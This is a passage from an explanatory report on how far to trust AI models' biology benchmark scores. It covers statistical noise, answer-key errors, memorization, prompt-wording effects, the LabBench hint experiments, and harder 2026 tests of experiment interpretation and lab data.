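Smaller differences are less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 3 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but the full test has only 279 questions, so a score of 61% has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of questions alone. On SecureBio's other tests, the new model did slightly better on human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and highly specialized biological knowledge. SecureBio concluded that there was no distinct step up in biological ability.

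Anthropic's recent reports have moved away from short questions. The biology part of its card for Mythos 5.1 covers longer tasks such as analyzing biological data, designing proteins and working with laboratory protocols, and Anthropic states that the model leads on most of these benchmarks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment of an exercise in which expert teams used the newer Mythos 5.2 for an open-ended research task. Anthropic found the model "highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis", but also found that it often showed poor judgment, for example by citing research that was only loosely relevant or treating a minor variation on existing work as new. A multiple-choice test can't detect this weakness because its writers have already chosen the question and the possible answers.

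### Clues in the answer options

When a model can't work out an answer, it can often still do better than blind guessing because some options are easy to rule out. For example, one BioEVAL image question is about the condition of a photographed adherent cell culture (cells that grow attached to a surface), described in the question as near the end of its growth phase. Two of the four options, that the culture is in very early growth and that there are no adherent cells, contradict that description. A model could rule them out without the photograph and have an even chance of picking the right answer from the remaining two.

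Test designers can check whether models rely on clues in the questions by rewriting the questions, as Holmes and colleagues did with their physics exam. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on SecureBio's updated virology test, which is more resistant to shortcuts. If much of its original score had come from clues, it should have done worse on the new version.

Chat users usually provide no answer options. The safest reading of a 90% multiple-choice score is that the model can recognize the right answer nine times out of ten when a specialist has listed it among the options. It could well produce the right answer less often without options.

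### Questions that models may have seen before

A model can also score well by having memorized the test. GPQA has been available to researchers since 2023, so its questions and answers could be in the training data of later models. Some researchers try to limit this leakage. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), for example, used GPQA Diamond but did not print or paraphrase any of its questions. The match between the companies' scores and Epoch AI's is evidence that the companies reported their results honestly, but it isn't evidence against memorization, because both used the same questions.

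BioEVAL's abstract-writing task has a similar problem. A model may already have seen the abstract it was asked to write, because the articles had been published, some of them years earlier, and most published abstracts are free to read online. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this. They also did not systematically remove author names and other identifying details from the texts.

If a model can search the web, leaked answers can affect its score even if they weren't in its training data. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Such a blocklist keeps the model off websites that might contain the answers.

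The simplest protection is to keep the questions private. Ye and colleagues plan to let developers test their models on BioEVAL through an API that does not reveal the correct answers. OpenAI went further with Bio-Probe, an exploratory test described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results from 2025 and 2026 that they had not yet shared publicly, so the model cannot have memorized them. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis. But Bio-Probe has about as few results as GPQA has biology questions, so its scores would be just as imprecise.

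### Wrong answer keys

Clues and leaks make models look better than they are. Errors in the answer key usually make them look worse, because correct answers are marked wrong.

Many of the questions that seemed too hard for the models were flawed. After testing the models, Ye and colleagues mixed the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models had answered correctly with 20 that every model had answered correctly. Seventeen experts from the participating groups reviewed the questions without knowing which were which. They flagged 16 of the hard questions and 5 of the easy ones. Nineteen of the flagged questions needed revision and two had to be removed. The reviewers often cited ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer.

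The team left all 21 questions out of the published scores, which was reasonable but made the models look better. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 323 of the remaining 359 questions correctly. If it missed all 16 flagged hard questions, its score on the original 380 would have been about 86% instead of 90%.

The other 340 questions did not go through this review. A quarter of the 20 easy questions reviewed needed changes, even though every model had agreed with the answer key. At that rate, about 85 of the unreviewed questions would also need revision. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, and a question that needs better wording can still have the right answer. Still, the possibility of flawed questions makes it hard to know how many of Gemini's 36 remaining misses were really mistakes.

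Humanity's Last Exam had a more serious problem. Published research directly contradicted an estimated 29% (±4 percentage points) of its official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues at FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for biology, made this estimate by checking the questions against the scientific literature with an AI search tool and human experts. They published the results in July 2025 as *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*.

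They blamed the way the exam was made. Its organizers accepted only questions that leading models had answered incorrectly, and reviewers did not have to fully check a question author's reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes the first filter, because a model that gives the true answer appears to fail. Phan and colleagues (2026), who created the exam, reported a lower figure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Experts who reviewed a similar subset, which also included health questions, disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

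If 29% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score only 71% on these questions. If 18% are wrong, it will score 82%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 64.5% on the whole exam with tools in June 2026. Most of that exam covers other subjects, so we can't calculate the model's true accuracy in biology, but errors in the answer key may account for a good part of the apparent gap.

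GPQA Diamond should have fewer such errors because two experts checked each question by answering it themselves. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) compared the responses of weaker and stronger models to find possible mistakes in the answer key. On 6 of 165 questions, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones agreed on an option that the key marks as wrong. The key may be mistaken, or the stronger models may have chosen a plausible wrong answer, since GPQA's wrong options were meant to be plausible. Only a specialist can tell which. The best models now miss only about 12 of the 198 questions, so even a handful of bad keys would account for much of their remaining error.

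## What in a prompt still changes the answer?

Rewording a clear question now has little effect on how often the strongest models get it right. Reasoning models already work step by step without the phrase that once helped most, "Let's think step by step". A prompt can still change the answer a great deal if it changes the task, for example by giving a different criterion for choosing genes, or if it specifies which evidence to look at.

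### How "think step by step" became redundant

Chain-of-thought prompting began with worked examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight sample math problems before each test question. The ordinary prompt gave only the final answer to each sample, while the new one also included the reasoning. One test problem was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary samples. After the worked ones, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Romanov and Niederer report that accuracy on GSM8K, a large set of such word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

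Only models with about 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gained anything. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than before. The gains were largest on complicated problems, and one-step problems improved very little or not at all.

Wei and colleagues then tested why the method worked. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no content, it did no better than with ordinary samples. It also did no better when it wrote the reasoning after the answer, so the worked samples were not simply making relevant knowledge easier to retrieve. Writing only an equation first didn't help much on GSM8K, because finding the equation was the hard part. The benefit apparently came from writing intermediate steps in words, which the answer could then build on.

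Asking a model to reason step by step can improve its answers even when the prompt includes no examples. In a 2022 experiment that Romanov and Niederer cite, this raised the score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

Developers then trained models to reason this way unasked, largely by rewarding correct final answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which covers models such as o3 and o4-mini, calls "think step by step" unnecessary for them and warns that it can sometimes hinder performance. The evidence that the phrase does harm is weaker than the evidence that it no longer helps. Romanov and Niederer cite an experiment in which the reasoning model o1-preview scored up to 36.3% lower than GPT-4o on tasks from cognitive psychology. Because the experiment compared two models, it suggests that reasoning can hurt performance on some tasks but doesn't test the effect of adding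 the phrase.

### Minimal and structured prompts

The most careful recent comparison of plain and engineered prompts comes from outside biology. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which measures logical reasoning and reading comprehension and requires no legal knowledge. Each model answered 1,037 multiple-choice questions with three different prompts. The minimal prompt gave the question type and asked for the answer. The structured prompt gave the model the role of an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and told it to identify the premises and conclusion, eliminate each wrong option with reasons, and confirm its choice. The constrained prompt required only a single letter.

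| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

None of the eight models showed a significant difference between prompts on the test as a whole. A test that is too small can miss a real difference, so Ku also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, they ruled out any difference above 2 percentage points in all nine comparisons. The only significant effect within a part of the test was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on logical reasoning with the structured prompt.

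A model that scores 98% has almost no room to improve, so its results can't show much about whether a better prompt would help. The two smallest models had plenty of room, but the structured prompt did not significantly help them either, although their scores varied too much to rule out a small effect. The models could also have memorized the answers in training, in which case the prompt would hardly matter. Ku argues against this because the strong models did about as well on 77 questions published after their training data ended.

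The letter-only result is a change from 2023, when telling GPT-4 not to explain its answers lowered its score on the physics exam. A reasoning model reasons before its visible answer begins, so the same instruction doesn't lower its score.

There is little reason to expect an expert role or a list of reasoning steps to help more on biology questions than on LSAT questions, at least when the model is strong and the question is clearly worded. Biology questions, unlike LSAT questions, usually require outside knowledge, but neither addition to the prompt supplies any biological facts.

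Switching off the models' reasoning made more difference than any of the prompts. GPT-5 fell from 98.8% to 95.5% on the large test, and Claude Opus 4 fell from 97.9% to 95.4%. On the 77 newer questions, GPT-5 lost 5 points and Claude Opus 4 lost 8.

The effect of reasoning effort can be much larger in biology. In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) gave OpenAI's models 129 problems that involve analyzing messy data from genomics and related fields. With the same prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3.7% of them without reasoning, 14.4% at low effort, 22.5% at medium and 28.7% at the maximum. For problems like these, using a chat app's fastest mode may reduce accuracy far more than phrasing the prompt badly. More reasoning does not overcome every difficulty, though. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, reasoning models wrote the most on chemistry questions but still did worse on them than on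 physics questions. They seem to have written more because the chemistry questions were harder for them.

### Telling a prompt effect from noise

On 1,037 questions, one of Ku's small models, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, scored within 1.5 points across the three prompts. It had seemed very sensitive to wording on the 77 newer questions, where it scored 53% with the minimal prompt, 60% with the structured one and 70% with the letter-only one, a significant difference (p = 0.01). The order of the three prompts also differed between the two results. With eight models to test, there is about an 8% chance that at least one will show a result as extreme as the one on the 77 questions even if the prompts make no difference.

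Smaller gaps than that often pass for evidence that a prompt works. Suppose prompt A scores 88% on 200 questions and prompt B scores 84%. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.88 × 0.12/200 + 0.84 × 0.16/200) = 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. The gap of 4 points is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good prompts would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

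If both prompts got the same 200 questions, you can compare the answers one by one, as Miller recommends. Most questions tell you nothing about which prompt is better, because the model gets them right with both or wrong with both. What matters is the number that it gets right only with A (call it b) and the number it gets right only with B (call it c). Prompt A led by 8 questions, so b − c = 8. The standard error of that lead, in questions, is

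√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

where n is the total number of questions. Both rows of this table have the same scores of 88% and 84%.

| How the answers relate | Right only with A | Right only with B | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 28 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Closely related | 10 | 2 | 2.3 |

In the first row, the prompts disagree on 48 questions and A wins slightly more than half, which could be luck. In the second, they disagree on 12 and A wins 10. If wording made no difference, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. With a strong model, the prompts usually disagree on few questions, as in the second row, because the model misses mostly the same questions each time.

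Ku counts the questions whose result changed in each direction, which helps distinguish a real effect from random changes. GPT-5 got 38 questions right only with reasoning on and 3 only with it off. When Ku shuffled the answer options for DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, the result changed on 308 questions, almost 30% of the test. But 150 of them went from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right, so the score hardly changed.

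### Expert roles

Telling a model to act as an expert is probably the most familiar prompting technique, but it has shown little benefit on factual questions. Romanov and Niederer summarize a test with 2,410 MMLU questions in which roles made no significant difference. In another test, a model scored about 30% on GPQA Diamond with or without the role of a physics expert. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because blind guessing would score 25%. The model therefore lacked the knowledge to answer most of the questions, and a role could not have supplied it.

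Romanov and Niederer list one clear gain from assigning a role, from 53.5% to 63.8% on a set of algebra problems. The role may have led the model to write out its working. If so, the gain was a chain-of-thought effect and is unlikely to recur in a reasoning model. Overall, they consider the advantage of expert roles small and unreliable.

Giving the model a role can still change the style of an answer, but less precisely than people may assume. When Romanov and Niederer asked Claude Opus 4.6 three times for keywords describing a clinician, all three lists included "empathetic" and "evidence-based", but only two included "authoritative" and only one included "patient". A user who wants a simple or cautious explanation is safer asking for it directly, as Ackerman did when he asked for detail.

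### Formatting and the order of a prompt

The largest formatting effects come from prompts that ordinary users never write. Su and colleagues tried 30 characters as separators between the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. Besides the 46-point range for GPT-4o mentioned earlier, they found ranges of 18 to 29 points on MMLU for three small open models, and a Llama model almost nine times larger was just as sensitive. GPT-4o averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 9 points, so its score of 33% with a question mark was an extreme case, and it accounts for more than half of the variance. Telling the model which character separated the examples made the scores more robust. These results don't apply directly to plain questions, which have no examples to separate, and none of the models tested were reasoning models.

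When a prompt includes a pasted document, the order of the question and the document can matter more. Romanov and Niederer gave three 2026 models a 2,671-word methods section and asked which protocol the researchers had used for creating a type of blood-vessel muscle cell "suitable for tissue engineering". The question could refer to making the cells or to building tissue from them. When the question came first, the models understood it as intended. When it came after the text, Claude Opus 4.6 understood it as intended in none of 10 runs, ChatGPT-5.4 in one and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three. This result comes from one question about one article, and it contradicts Google's advice to put the main request last. A clearer question might have made the order irrelevant.

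A plain question can also mislead a model by assuming something false. Romanov and Niederer combined the introduction of an article on metals that return to their original shape with the results and conclusion of another on soft gel sensors. They asked nine models, five times each, how the sections were connected. The models identified the mismatch in 28 of 45 runs. When asked instead whether the article flowed naturally and whether anything stood out, they identified it in 35 runs. When both questions were asked together, along with the document, all nine models identified it every time. People who know the subject would be more likely to see that their question was leading.

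### Prompts written by an algorithm

Software might be better than people at finding the best wording. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) used a program that tests a prompt, has a model criticize the errors, rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that do best. They optimized prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and then tried them on three other models. The two tasks were GPQA Diamond and writing algebra proofs that a computer can check.

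On the proofs, the optimized prompt raised DeepSeek's score from 86% with a simple prompt to 100%. It also helped GPT-5.4-mini, but GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with a hand-written chain-of-thought prompt. On GPQA, DeepSeek rose from 91.67% to 94.44%, while the other models did no better with the optimized prompt than with the best hand-written one.

All the scores are multiples of 1/36, which suggests each test had 36 questions. If so, DeepSeek gained only one question on GPQA, answering 34 correctly instead of 33. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error for 36 questions is 5 percentage points, so we can't conclude much from the gain or its failure to transfer. If the questions were a random sample of GPQA Diamond, only three or four were about biology.

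The optimized prompts were about twice as long as the program's starting prompts. Besides improving the wording, the program added technical advice, such as a theorem about polynomials for the algebra task and a method from quantum field theory for GPQA, so some of the improvement may have come from the added technical information. Pandey and colleagues conclude that such prompts capture patterns specific to one model. If so, a prompt recommended online for one chatbot may not help with another, or with the same chatbot after an update.

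### One data table, two lists of genes

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, March 2026) seems to show that prompt wording still matters a lot in biology. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table comparing gene activity in lung tumors and nearby lymph nodes. For each gene, the table listed the size of the difference and a p-value adjusted for the number of genes tested. No gene passed the usual 5% threshold. Riasat asked each model which 20 of the 127 genes with adjusted p-values between 5% and 15% were most likely to show real differences.

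To compare two lists, Riasat used Jaccard similarity, the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two 20-gene lists have 10 genes in common. Each list also has 10 genes that the other lacks, so there are 30 different genes and the similarity is 10/30, or 0.33. Similarity ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

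Each model gave nearly the same list every time it received the same prompt. But when Riasat switched between two similar prompts, the lists had a similarity of 1.00 for Claude, 0.74 for ChatGPT and 0.08 for Gemini. For lists of 20, that means 20 shared genes for Claude, 17 for ChatGPT and 3 for Gemini, which is about as many as two lists drawn at random from the 127 genes would share.

The two prompts differ in meaning, though Riasat describes them as semantically equivalent. One told the model to use both the size of the difference and the p-value. The other told it to rank mainly by size and use the p-value only to break ties. Someone who followed both carefully could well produce two different lists. Riasat acknowledges that the change in emphasis may have shifted the criteria.

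Gemini may have followed the instructions most literally. On a nearly identical version of the first prompt, its list matched a ranking by p-value alone, so it probably switched from one column of the table to the other. ChatGPT's list shared only 5 genes with that ranking, which suggests it was already giving a lot of weight to size. Claude's list shared none. In another ranking task, none of the 20 gene names Claude returned in each run were in the table, so its lists may have agreed perfectly between prompts because it repeated the same mistake.

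The stability on repetition is also less impressive than it sounds, because Riasat used a setting that makes the program pick the most likely token every time, while chat apps generally leave in more randomness. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who checks an answer by asking again, because repeating the question would not have revealed that the list depended on a choice of criterion. A novice who just asked for "the most important genes" would have left that choice to the model.

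### Twenty laboratory decisions

The information in a prompt can affect the answer much more than the wording does, and a striking recent example involves choosing experiments. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) describe a benchmark that their company, Gamow Labs, built from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, the model receives the records the laboratory had at the time, without the researchers' interpretation or choice, and must commit to a next step. The instructions do not point out which records matter.

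The score depends on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Biologists reviewed every task. The company reworked tasks that a model passed too easily, so the benchmark is harder than a typical sample of laboratory decisions. Five models attempted each task once, as agents that could work through the files on their own.

| Model | Criteria passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
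| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% |

The top two models are effectively tied, although GPT-6 Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Claude Opus 5.5 took 35. The models tended to fail the same criteria. Of the 406 criteria, 182 were met by none of the five models and only 31 by all five.

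The models were better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. They passed 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, such as what a measurement showed, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No model met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The best result on the 70 criteria for designing experiments was 9%.

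These scores measure agreement with one laboratory's decisions. Li and Ho warn that real data often allow several defensible analyses, so a benchmark can mark a reasonable choice as wrong. They used simulated data for GeneBench-Pro partly to avoid this. Gamow Labs' announcement also gives no score for human biologists on the same tasks, so it is hard to say how far 41% is below an expert's score.

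### What one added sentence changed

To check that their criteria could be met, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every model had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without stating the answer. The model then made the right decision in all five cases, and its overall task scores rose by between 5 and 55 points.

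| Task | Score without hint | Score with hint |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next two experiments on a drug response | 20% | 75% |
| Reviewing a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Picking RNA copies that may code for proteins | 50% | 82% |
| Weighing evidence on a DNA pattern across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choosing a way to prepare DNA for sequencing | 35% | 40% |

In the first task, the laboratory had compared four compounds that kill cells. One of them caused an unusually strong early response in NF-κB, a signaling system involved in inflammation and cell survival. That response might have been killing the cells or just accompanying their death. Four of the five models designed an experiment to find out which, but ranked it second. With the hint "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander," GPT-6 Astra passed 15 of 20 criteria, compared with 4 without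 it.

In the sequencing task, an enzyme cut DNA into pieces, and a graph for each set of conditions showed how long the pieces were. All five models chose conditions where the most common length was 238 base pairs, overlooking a broad shoulder of much longer pieces that the enzyme had not cut properly. The laboratory had chosen conditions with a peak at 210 base pairs and no such shoulder. When given a hint to judge each graph "by its whole size distribution", GPT-6 Astra chose the same conditions as the laboratory. Its score rose by only one criterion, so most of its other mistakes on the task did not result from choosing the wrong conditions.

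Each hinted task was run only once, but luck is unlikely to explain all five changes. If the model had a 20% chance of getting each decision right on a second try without help, it would get all five right about once in 3,000 attempts. The hinted runs therefore show that these five decisions could be reached from the records, though this may not be true of the other criteria that no model met.

### Did the hints reveal knowledge or supply it?

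Reilly and colleagues conclude more broadly that the hints "add no biology; they redirect attention" and that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it. Some of the results support this. GPT-6 Astra needed to know what a shoulder of long DNA pieces means to use the hint about the graphs, and the hint did not explain that. In the drug task, most of the models had already come up with the right experiment.

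But a hint can supply the hard part of an answer without stating the answer. The drug task asked which experiment should come first, and the hint gave the rule for deciding, which was to choose the one that separates cause from coincidence. A model that had the right experiment on its list then had very little left to work out. The other hint had a similar effect because it steered the model away from the one feature that made the wrong conditions look better.

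Some tests in *Unspoken Hints* (2025) gave models a hint containing the equation for a math problem but not its result. In a difficult word problem, setting up the equation is most of the work, as Wei and colleagues found when having models write only an equation before answering did little to improve results on GSM8K. Li and Ho applied the same reasoning to biology. Their prompts specify the quantity to estimate but not the method, because a prompt that prescribes the method tests only whether the model can carry it out.

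Consistent with Gamow Labs' account, Li and Ho also found that models often noticed a warning sign in the data and then went on with an analysis that the sign should have ruled out. Stronger models improved more at acting on such signs than at noticing them. The LabBench hints may have worked by getting models to act on what they noticed. If so, the models had the facts and techniques but lacked the judgment to tell which of them should decide the matter. That judgment is a large part of what an expert biologist contributes, so "no biology" is too strong.

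A better experiment could narrow this down by having someone who had not seen the models' mistakes write one general piece of advice to add to all 20 tasks. It could also include misleading hints, such as advice to put the quickest experiment first. If a model follows those just as readily, its success with the good hints shows that it was following advice more than recognizing that the advice was right. The experiment would also need many more runs. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), an experiment on hints in general-knowledge questions, sampled 200 to 500 answers per question in each main condition, including one without a hint.

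Gamow Labs offers to produce more tasks of this kind at scale, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that models know the biology but can't yet choose experiments, which makes those tasks more valuable. That is a reason to want independent repetitions of the hint test, though not to doubt the scores.

The scores without hints better indicate what an ordinary user can expect, because the people who wrote the hints knew what the laboratory had decided and how the models had gone wrong. A user who could tell GPT-6 Astra which feature of a graph to look at would have little need to ask it which conditions to choose.

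Asking a model to check its answer requires no such expertise, but it doesn't always work. In the test with the ambiguous question about muscle cells, Romanov and Niederer also asked the models to reflect on their answers. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0 to 9 correct runs out of 10 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3 to 10, but ChatGPT-5.4 only from 1 to 3. In an earlier study that they cite, asking models to correct their own answers to GSM8K math problems didn't improve the answers and sometimes made them worse.

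## Which biology questions do current models still get wrong?

Models that answer nine in ten multiple-choice questions correctly get at least half of the questions wrong in several harder tests from 2026. The harder questions require answers that a textbook doesn't contain, such as a conclusion from a particular experiment, an interpretation of a messy image, an exact DNA sequence or a decision that a specialist would accept. Specialists wrote most of these questions, so they are clearer than a novice's would be.

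The scores also go out of date quickly. Companies have since replaced many of the models tested, and the best current ones probably do better.

### Conclusions from one experiment

*BABE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains sets of three questions, many of them about figures, based on recent research articles, reviews and specialist books. One set concerns an enzyme complex that cuts RNA at regularly spaced sites. Researchers want to use it to remove a faulty stretch of RNA in a cell and then join the loose ends. The first question shows how three joining enzymes work and asks which one suits the plan. The cutter leaves a hydroxyl group on one end and a ring-shaped phosphate on the other, so the correct answer is RTCB, the enzyme that joins ends of this type.

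The second question shows which shortened RNAs the researchers found and asks how often the complex cut at each of five sites. To illustrate the required method with invented figures, suppose 50% of the shortened RNAs had lost the stretch between sites 2 and 4, 30% between 2 and 5, 15% between 3 and 4, and 5% between 1 and 5. Each deletion takes two cuts, so you add up the percentages of all the products that involve a site. That gives 80 for site 2, 65 for site 4, 35 for site 5, 15 for site 3 and 5 for site 1, which matches the order in the answer key. A model that used only the most common product could identify sites 2 and 4 as important but could not rank one above the other.

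The third question is which two of five guide RNAs would best remove an unwanted stop signal. The answer depends on where the frequently cut sites are, so a mistake on the second question can cause a mistake on the third.

In February 2026, GPT-5.1 had the best score, 52.3%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.0% and OpenAI's older o3 scored 51.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.9% when it reasoned before answering and 31.7% when it didn't. Reviewers had used language models to help remove simple questions, which makes the test harder than a typical set of questions about research articles.

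Zhou and colleagues also gave several models the same questions up to eight times. GPT-5.1 averaged 55% over eight attempts, but scored 76% when only its best attempt at each question counted. If each attempt at every question had had an independent 55% chance of being right, its best-of-eight score would have been 99.8%. So it almost always got some questions right, got others right now and then, and never earned about a quarter of the marks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that even leading models need at least four to six attempts. Repeated attempts only help someone who can tell which one is correct, and a novice usually can't.

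GPT-5.1 scored 51.8% on question sets labeled "strong correlation" and 52.9% on the others, while Gemini 3 Pro had a wider gap, 49.1% against 55.2%. It is hard to tell from these scores whether models do worse when each question builds on the last, because the paper defines the label in two ways. In one place it means that later answers depend on earlier ones, and in another it means that the question is close to the main point of the source.

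### What happens to a disturbed cell

In a perturbation question, the task is to predict the effect of a deliberate change to a cell, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug, or to infer the cause from the effect. Biologists ask these questions when they look for drug targets, and the answer often isn't in any textbook because it depends on the type of cell.

*CellChain* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 18 models on 590 cases from real experiments. The prompt told the model to act as a biology expert and supplied the evidence it should use.

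| What the model has to work out | Cases | Blind guessing | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How badly a cell needs a gene (three levels) | 240 | 33% | 57.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Which signaling molecule the cells received | 110 | 25% | 75.5% | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Which of two cell lines is more sensitive to a drug | 240 | 50% | 70.8% | GPT-OSS-20B |

These scores overstate how well the models interpreted experiments. One signaling question describes how gene activity changed in a type of immune cell, and the model has to choose between leptin, an interferon, interleukin-1 alpha and interleukin-16. GBP1 and CXCL10, two genes that interferons normally switch on, became slightly less active. The prompt also lists biological processes, including T cell activation and the movement of immune cells toward a signal. Those processes point to interleukin-16, which attracts cells that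 carry the protein CD4.

The list is a strong clue because Xia and colleagues based it on what is known about the molecule they had used. When they removed the list and gave the models only the measurements and the cell type, the best score fell to 30%, and 14 of the 18 models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. One scored 7%, so far below chance that it must have systematically preferred wrong answers. A model may, for example, recognize GBP1 and CXCL10 as interferon genes but overlook that their activity went down. However, the changes in that example were small, and it may be impossible to identify the molecule from them.

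Gemini 3.8 Flash's score of 75.5% with the clue is also less certain than a score on 110 cases would usually be. The cases involve only 11 different molecules, so a model that misunderstands one of them may miss ten questions. Xia and colleagues give a 95% interval of 51% to 95%.

The drug questions can be answered with a different shortcut. Besides the gene activity of the two cell lines after treatment, the prompt includes each line's past sensitivity to other drugs. In one case, line B's gene activity changed about twice as much as line A's at the highest dose, but line A had been far more sensitive to other drugs. Xia and colleagues tried ignoring the new experiment and picking the line with the higher average past sensitivity. When every drug counted equally, this rule was right 64.2% of the time, and no model did better.

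Some models apparently relied on little besides past sensitivity. If a model used nothing else, swapping the two cell lines' histories would reverse all its choices, so its scores with the correct and swapped histories would add up to 100%. GPT-OSS-20B scored 64.2% and 35.8%, which add up to exactly 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.8% and 35.1%, which add up to 95.9%. When the models had the new measurements but no histories, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 43%, no better than guessing and perhaps worse. They may have treated a larger change in a line's gene activity as a sign that the drug harmed it more.

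The gene questions are also difficult because Xia and colleagues hid the genes' names to keep models from recalling the answers. In one question, the model is told only that the gene has a role in pathways such as growth signaling, blood clotting and immunity. A biologist with the same list would also struggle to say how badly a leukemia cell needs the gene. Users would normally give the name, so the 57.5% is a poor guide to the results they would get.

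### Gels, plates and microscope images

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to test models on the kind of lab results that never appear in articles, such as a gel with an extra band or a plate with too few colonies. The benchmark has 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI was concerned that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday work. OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra but also lists areas where models still fall short.

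Gels, which sort pieces of DNA by length, are an example of this ambiguity. Suppose a student tries to insert a 1,000-base-pair gene into a 5,000-base-pair plasmid (a small ring of DNA). She treats the result with an enzyme that cuts on both sides of the gene, and the gel shows bands at 1,000, 5,000 and 6,000. The first two are the expected pieces. The third is probably plasmid that the enzyme cut on only one side of the gene, so the insertion seems to have worked but the cutting was incomplete.

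But a plasmid that never took up the gene would also produce a band at 5,000. The gel therefore can't show that all the plasmids carry the gene, and a careful answer would point this out and suggest testing individual colonies. A model could fail this task by missing a faint band, or by identifying all three bands but not both explanations for the one at 5,000.

With 100 tasks, a gain of a few points from one model to the next could be due to chance. *BIABench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can analyze microscope images, has only 16 tasks, so each is worth more than 6 points.

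A much larger test, *LifeSciBench* by Liu, Ho and colleagues, gives a better idea of how much harder questions become when they include images and other files. For this test, 173 scientists with PhDs and industry experience wrote 750 tasks, each with its own rubric. More than half of the tasks include web links or files, such as photographs of gels, spreadsheets or DNA sequences. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points.

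GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialized model for the life sciences, passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or links. GPT-5.5, a general model, passed 29.9% and 21.9%. GPT-Rosalind's 17-point gap is about five standard errors, so chance can't explain it. But the tasks with files may also require harder biology, and many of the files aren't images. Reading files is a weakness, but even if GPT-Rosalind had done as well with files as without them, its overall pass rate would have risen only from 36% to 45%, and most of its failures would have remained.

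### Sequences that have to be exact

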